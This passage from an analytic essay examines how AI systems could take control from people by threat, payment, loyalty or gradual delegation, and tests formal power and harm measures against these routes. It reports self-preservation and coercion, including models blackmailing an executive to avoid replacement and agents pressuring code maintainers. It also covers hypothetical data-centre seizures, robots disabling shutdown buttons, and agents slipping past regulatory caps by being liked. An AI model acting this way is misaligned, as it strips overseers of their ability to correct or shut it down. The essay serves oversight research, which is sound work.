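A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of every cut but still decides whether to have the operation. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to capable and well-meaning AI systems could similarly be good for people, who are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent. He compares keeping people in charge in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Chin and colleagues also hold that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. The housing association's tenants may well have got faster repairs in year 6, but they and the board no longer had a practical way to change course if the agent served them badly.

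Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with AI's help. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but people can respond only to changes they recognise as harmful. *Memetic Capture* doubts that elections, boycotts and public consultations would be enough to deal with cultural change, because they all depend on people's present preferences. Davidson expects people who let AI exploit them to do visibly badly, so that others copy those who flourish instead. That may work for addiction, whose effects neighbours can see, but it would help less if people's idea of flourishing changed.

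### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that the scenario leaves out most of what societies do when threatened. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows the process down. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before any such AI exists, and he calls this a social singularity.

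Events in September 2026 fit Jedlička's prediction that mobilisation would meet counter-mobilisation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules. The dispute shows that society isn't passive, but the side urging caution may not win.

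Resistance can also favour AI. Jedlička includes attachment among the forces that could redirect events, and the users who campaigned for GPT-4o were resisting its withdrawal.

His criticism refutes any version of the argument that depends on people not resisting. A more limited version still holds, because people may become less able to resist as they delegate more. In year 1, a strike by the housing officers would have stopped every repair, but by year 6 no housing officers were left to strike.

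## What the cases share, and which measures could tell the routes apart

The housing association's board always had the right to cancel its agent's contract, but by year 6 it could no longer use that right. In most of the other cases, people kept control or soon got it back.

| Case | What people faced | Could they refuse at no loss? | How they responded | Could people take control back? | Did the AI seek it? | Evidence |
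|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail of an executive | Exposure of an affair if the replacement went ahead | No | The executive was fictional | Not tested | Yes, in many runs | Experimental |
| Attack on a matplotlib maintainer | A hostile article after he rejected code | No, but he had no warning | He kept the code out and replied in public | The agent gained none | Probably, though its operator may have been involved | Observed |
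| AI-run shops | Goods for money, or work for wages | Yes | They haggled, and some took jobs | Yes, companies held the money | No, its operators gave it the task | Observed |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | Loss of a model they were fond of | Yes, the model asked for nothing | Thousands campaigned for it | Yes, at the second attempt | No known sign of it | Observed |
| Companion apps | A plea or a hint when they said goodbye | Yes | They stayed up to 98 seconds on average | Yes, by leaving | Unclear | Experimental |
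| Appeal for donations | Arguments for giving to a charity | Yes | They gave 21.3 pence more than the control group | Not the gift, but later giving was unaffected | No, researchers instructed it | Experimental |
| Invented contributors | Pressure to approve harmful code | Yes, as far as anyone knows | The maintainer refused | The agent gained none | Yes, while trying to solve a test | Observed during an experiment |
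| Seizure of a data centre | Locked doors | They had no choice to make | They had no say | Only by force or by cutting off supplies | Yes | Hypothetical |
| Gradual handover of housing | A cheaper service every year | Yes at first, but not by year 6 | The board accepted each step | Less easily each year | No | Hypothetical |

No real person in these cases gave in to a threat from an AI system, and both open-source maintainers held out under pressure. People mostly went along with an AI when they could have refused without losing anything, as with the donors and the shop's staff. Boulding would have expected this, because he thought people overrated threats. But two maintainers are a tiny sample, and both were defending a project with rules and colleagues behind it. An executive trying to hide an affair might respond differently.

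How hard an AI system tried is also a poor guide to how much it gained. GPT-4o stayed in service for an extra half-year, though it made no known attempt to, while the agents that invented contributors gained nothing. In the hypothetical housing association, the agent ends up doing everything without ever asking for more authority. Tests that look only for attempts to gain control would miss some of the ways people could lose control.

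In all the observed cases, somebody outside the AI's influence could still refuse it and enforce the refusal. Andon Labs could cancel Luna's card, and OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o regardless of what its admirers wanted. The housing association lost this protection when its last officer left.

Nine cases can suggest such patterns but can't establish them. Gleditsch criticised Boulding for choosing examples selectively, and any list of cases picked to illustrate different kinds of power has the same fault. The list would also omit any AI system that had gained control without anyone noticing.

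### How good the experimental evidence is

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that could help a system escape its developers' control, including self-preservation, persuasion and strategic deception. Three authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

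Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 ratings in all. No study provided high-quality evidence that models had a dangerous property. The only top rating went to a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness, or knowledge of their own circumstances. Overall, Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They called autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness "weakly implausible".

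These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the danger. "Weakly plausible" means that the evidence supports the property but has serious weaknesses. Other raters might have graded the evidence differently. Uuk and colleagues estimate that under stricter standards only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible, while under more generous ones strategic deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) could both reach "highly plausible".

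Anthropic's blackmail experiments counted as weakly plausible evidence of agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Uuk and colleagues note that the models sometimes justified their actions by the company's interests rather than their own survival. The scenario also gave the model only a harmful way to protect its goal, so it may have been solving the immediate problem rather than trying to survive. This fits Gomez's finding that blackmail nearly disappeared once models had another way to object.

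No study received the best grade for how well its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers can't create the conditions that would test them fully. Observed incidents, such as the attack that harmed Shambaugh, did happen in the real world, but nobody controlled the conditions. AISI's agents approached real people during a controlled test, but only because something had gone wrong.

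The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newer Claude models that scored zero on the blackmail test and the persuasion experiments of 2026. Its rating for persuasion depends on two older studies, which Uuk and colleagues criticise for their narrow conditions. The later experiments involved professional canvassers and real donations, which addresses part of that criticism, but they still used only text.

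The review also covers only systems that actively resist oversight, which excludes passive loss of control such as the housing association's. Of the nine cases in the table, it assesses only the blackmail experiments. Its ratings therefore don't measure the strength of the evidence for control through trade, attachment or gradual delegation.

### The overseer's side

The agent in the data centre got the same POWER score, and the same empowerment score, for blackmail as for an equally successful appeal to loyalty. An obvious alternative is to score the overseer.

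She values refusing the agent and staying unharmed at 10. Yielding unharmed is worth 4 to her, because she doesn't think the agent should have the machines. Refusing and then seeing her private messages published is worth 0, and yielding for pay is worth 12.

Before the agent contacts her, she has two options, to keep the machines or to give them up, and she still has two under each route. If the rewards of the two options are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, the better one averages 2/3. Her POWER is therefore 2/3 in every case, and her empowerment is 1 bit. The threat makes one of her options much worse, but POWER doesn't reflect this because it averages over every goal she might have, including having her messages published. Counting her options therefore fails to detect the threat, as counting the agent's options did.

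Measured by her own values, the result differs for each route. The last column below shows where she ends up if she does whatever seems best to her at the time, compared with the 10 she would have had without the agent.

| Situation | Value of refusing | Value of yielding | Her POWER | Change from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 10 | 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Threat | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | −6 |
| Payment | 10 | 12 | 2/3 | +2 |
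| Loyalty, by her new values | 10 | 11 | 2/3 | +1 |
| Loyalty, by her old values | 10 | 4 | 2/3 | −6 |

Loyalty has two rows because it changes what she wants. After years of working with the agent, she has grown fond of it, and the value she puts on yielding has risen from 4 to 11. By her new values, handing over the machines leaves her better off by 1. By her old values she loses 6, as much as she would under the threat. A third possible answer is that she loses nothing, because she can still refuse, and so the best result open to her by her old values is still worth 10.

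This makes integrative power the hardest of the three to judge. Threats and payments change what will happen to her but not what she cares about, so we can use the same preferences to judge whether she is better off before and after. Loyalty changes what she cares about, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones are always the right standard. A new father gives up evenings out that he used to love, and few people would say he is worse off just because his younger self would have hated the change. But few would accept a cult member's delight at giving away her house as proof that she had gained.

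The father and the cult member differ largely in how their values changed, and in whether they would accept the change if they understood how it had happened. The overseer's scores don't contain this information, and asking her doesn't settle the matter, because she will answer according to her new values. If the agent had instead convinced her that its drug research would save lives, an outsider could at least check whether that was true, but there is no similar way to check whether she is right to be fond of the agent.

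A waiting period would help if her feelings were temporary. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect on people's policy opinions had disappeared after about ten months. Waiting would help less with attachments like the ones people had to GPT-4o, which had often lasted longer than that. For a permanent handover, a cautious rule would be to go ahead only if it looks good by both her old and her new values. This rule would allow the handover in the payment case, but not in the threat or loyalty cases. It would also block some sincere changes of heart, which is reasonable when the decision is permanent, but not when somebody merely wants to stay late to help.

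### Measuring harm against a baseline

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the comparison with a baseline into a formal measure. To show why one is needed, the paper describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment, 10 percent of the total, would have lived without it. The survival rates don't show this difference, just as the agent's scores don't show whether it used blackmail.

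In their definition, an action harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off if the agent had taken a default action instead, and benefits her to the extent that she would have been worse off. If the default is never to contact the overseer, yielding to the threat harms the overseer by 6 and accepting the payment benefits her by 2. If she yields to the threat 60 percent of the time and the agent carries it out whenever she refuses, which harms her by 10, the average harm is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10, or 7.6.

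An agent could still get a good score for blackmail. It might threaten her, take the machines and then send her a present worth 8. She would end up at 12, just as if it had paid her, and the measure would record a benefit of 2 and no harm.

A second number, the change in the value of refusing, would show that the agent had used a threat. The threat lowers the value of refusing from 10 to 0, whether or not a present follows, while payment or loyalty leaves it at 10. The same test separates the robber from the shopkeeper. Her final position isn't enough to identify a threat, because a blackmailer can improve it with a present afterwards.

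Both numbers require a choice of baseline. Richens and colleagues recommend a default that suits the case, such as a placebo in a drug trial. The choice is harder for the company that drained a town's wells and then sold the town water, because its customers are better off than if it refused to sell but worse off than if it had never come. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default level of well-being in its definition of harm, which could be set at the level the townspeople had before the company drained their wells. Both approaches require someone to decide what people were entitled to expect.

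These definitions also assume that the person has one fixed set of values. They can show how harmful the threat was, but not which of the two verdicts on loyalty is correct.

### Measures that leave out what people want

Some researchers avoid the problem of changing values by ignoring what a person actually wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them from behaviour. They measure how many goals a person could achieve if she had them:

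power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)²

Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable control. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, scores log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

If each possible outcome counts as one goal, the overseer has 1 bit of power before the agent contacts her and still has 1 bit under every route. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from axioms, one of which, neutrality, requires that all goals count equally. Being able to have her secrets published therefore adds as much to her power as being able to keep them private.

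A modeller could make the score reflect the threat by choosing different goals. Suppose the three goals are to refuse, with or without harm; to refuse unharmed; and to yield. Without the threat, the threatened person can achieve all three, so she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Under the threat she can't refuse unharmed, so she has 1 bit. But the score falls only because the modeller counted refusing unharmed as a separate goal and didn't do the same for refusing and being harmed.

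The score for loyalty depends on the kind of loyalty. If the overseer has acquired a new goal, the score doesn't change, because the formula ignores which goal she has. But Heitzig and Potham also allow for habits that people follow without much thought. If habit makes the overseer yield half the time even when she wants to refuse, her power falls to log₂ (0.25 + 1), or about 0.32 bits. The score therefore usefully distinguishes an overseer who wants to help from one who can no longer reliably refuse, although an observer may find it hard to tell which she is.

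Because the score ignores her actual goals, an AI system also can't improve it by persuading her to be content with less. This matters because Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase people's power, not just measure it. They tested the idea in a small simulated world where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where she wanted to go.

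Their method of combining several people's scores also strongly protects anyone with little power. Under the setting they chose in 2025, if one person loses their last choice between two outcomes, no gain to another person who already has at least that much power can offset the loss. The overseer has exactly this much power, so the method would count heavily against locking her out. It would not protect her from blackmail, because a blackmailed overseer still has two outcomes to choose from.

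*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures empowerment against a baseline. In its setting, an assistant serves one user while a bystander pursues her own goals nearby. The paper counts the bystander as disempowered if her actions have less influence on what happens than they would with a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

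Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grid worlds and found that the bystander lost influence in between 27 and 96 percent of them, depending on what the assistant could do and how they had trained it. The rate was highest when the assistant could freeze the bystander and tried to help by working out the user's goal. They suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. In the same worlds, an assistant trained to increase the user's influence disempowered the bystander only 27 percent of the time.

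Freezing someone is direct action in the sense that nothing she does affects the result. If the agent in the data centre locked the overseer out, her influence over who ran the machines would also fall from 1 bit to 0. So the measure can detect a route that none of Boulding's three sentences describes.

The measure works badly for blackmail. Under Yang and colleagues' definition, a person's influence depends on how she actually behaves. An overseer who would always refuse without pressure has 0 bits before contact, because her choice never varies. If a threat makes her give in 60 percent of the time, her score rises to 0.97 bits, although she is worse off. If the calculation instead has her choose at random, she has 1 bit both before and after the threat. Because the measure takes no account of her values, it can detect when an option is physically blocked, as by a locked door, but can't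 identify a threat.

### The case for ignoring the route

For some purposes, the agent's route doesn't matter. An engineer deciding whether she could shut down a system needs to know what it could do to stop her, and the same machines are equally useful to an agent whether it got them through fear or affection. Uuk and colleagues also focus on what AI systems can do, because they want to know whether dangerous abilities exist before considering whether safeguards would contain them.

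A measure that excused consensual routes would also be easy to exploit. Suppose a regulator caps an agent's POWER at 0.7 but doesn't count control that people gave it willingly. An agent with a POWER of 0.8 would break the rule if it had used blackmail but not if it had won the overseer's affection. Developers who trained systems to stay within the rule could unintentionally end up with systems that are very good at being liked. Such an agent would not need to pay the overseer, because she would have gained from the handover as judged by her new values.

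Consent can also become outdated. The baker hired her delivery agent freely, but after her assistant left, she could no longer do without it. A regulator who had approved the original contract would have missed the change.

Heitzig and Potham give another reason for caution. In their analysis, a robot designed to increase human power would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people could do less without its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if people depended on the robot enough. They also accept that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would reduce what people could achieve. People may well benefit from the work of a robot with this goal, but they can't rely on being able to switch it off.

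### What the route adds

The route matters a great deal when people need to notice that they are losing control, get it back and prevent the same thing from happening again. The argument for ignoring the route does work for deciding how much an agent should be able to do.

The warning signs differ from case to case. A blackmailer has to send a message, which the victim can show to somebody else. A trading agent leaves payments and contracts that an auditor can inspect. Users' growing attachment to an AI may look like a sign of a successful product, and gradual delegation may look like a way of lowering costs. A company that searched its agent's messages for threats would find nothing wrong in the cases of attachment and delegation.

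The routes also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A blackmail victim usually wants to escape and will cooperate with anyone who can protect her. A customer can leave if she still has a good alternative. Loyal users may resist an attempt to take control back. After people have delegated work for a long time, they may all agree that they should take it back but find that nobody knows how to do it.

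The right remedy also depends on the route, which a POWER score doesn't identify. For example, agents in three data centres could each have a POWER of 0.8. At the first, the overseer is afraid that the agent will publish her messages. Her employer can offer her protection and pass the decision to a colleague whom the agent can't blackmail. At the second, the agent pays the overseer, so freezing its account removes her reason to cooperate. At the third, the overseer is devoted to the agent. Freezing its account would achieve nothing there, but requiring the agreement of a second overseer who has never worked with the agent might help.

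Regulators can use both kinds of information without creating the loophole. They could base limits on everything an agent can do, including what people have consented to let it do, and use evidence about its route to decide what else to watch for. That evidence could tighten a limit but never loosen it, so an agent could lose access for threatening someone but could not gain any by being well liked.

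This would sometimes restrict an honest and well-liked system as tightly as one whose intentions were unknown. Such a restriction would be hard to justify for a shopping assistant that people could replace in an afternoon, but much easier to justify for an agent seeking permanent control of a data centre, because people who misjudged its character could not refuse later.
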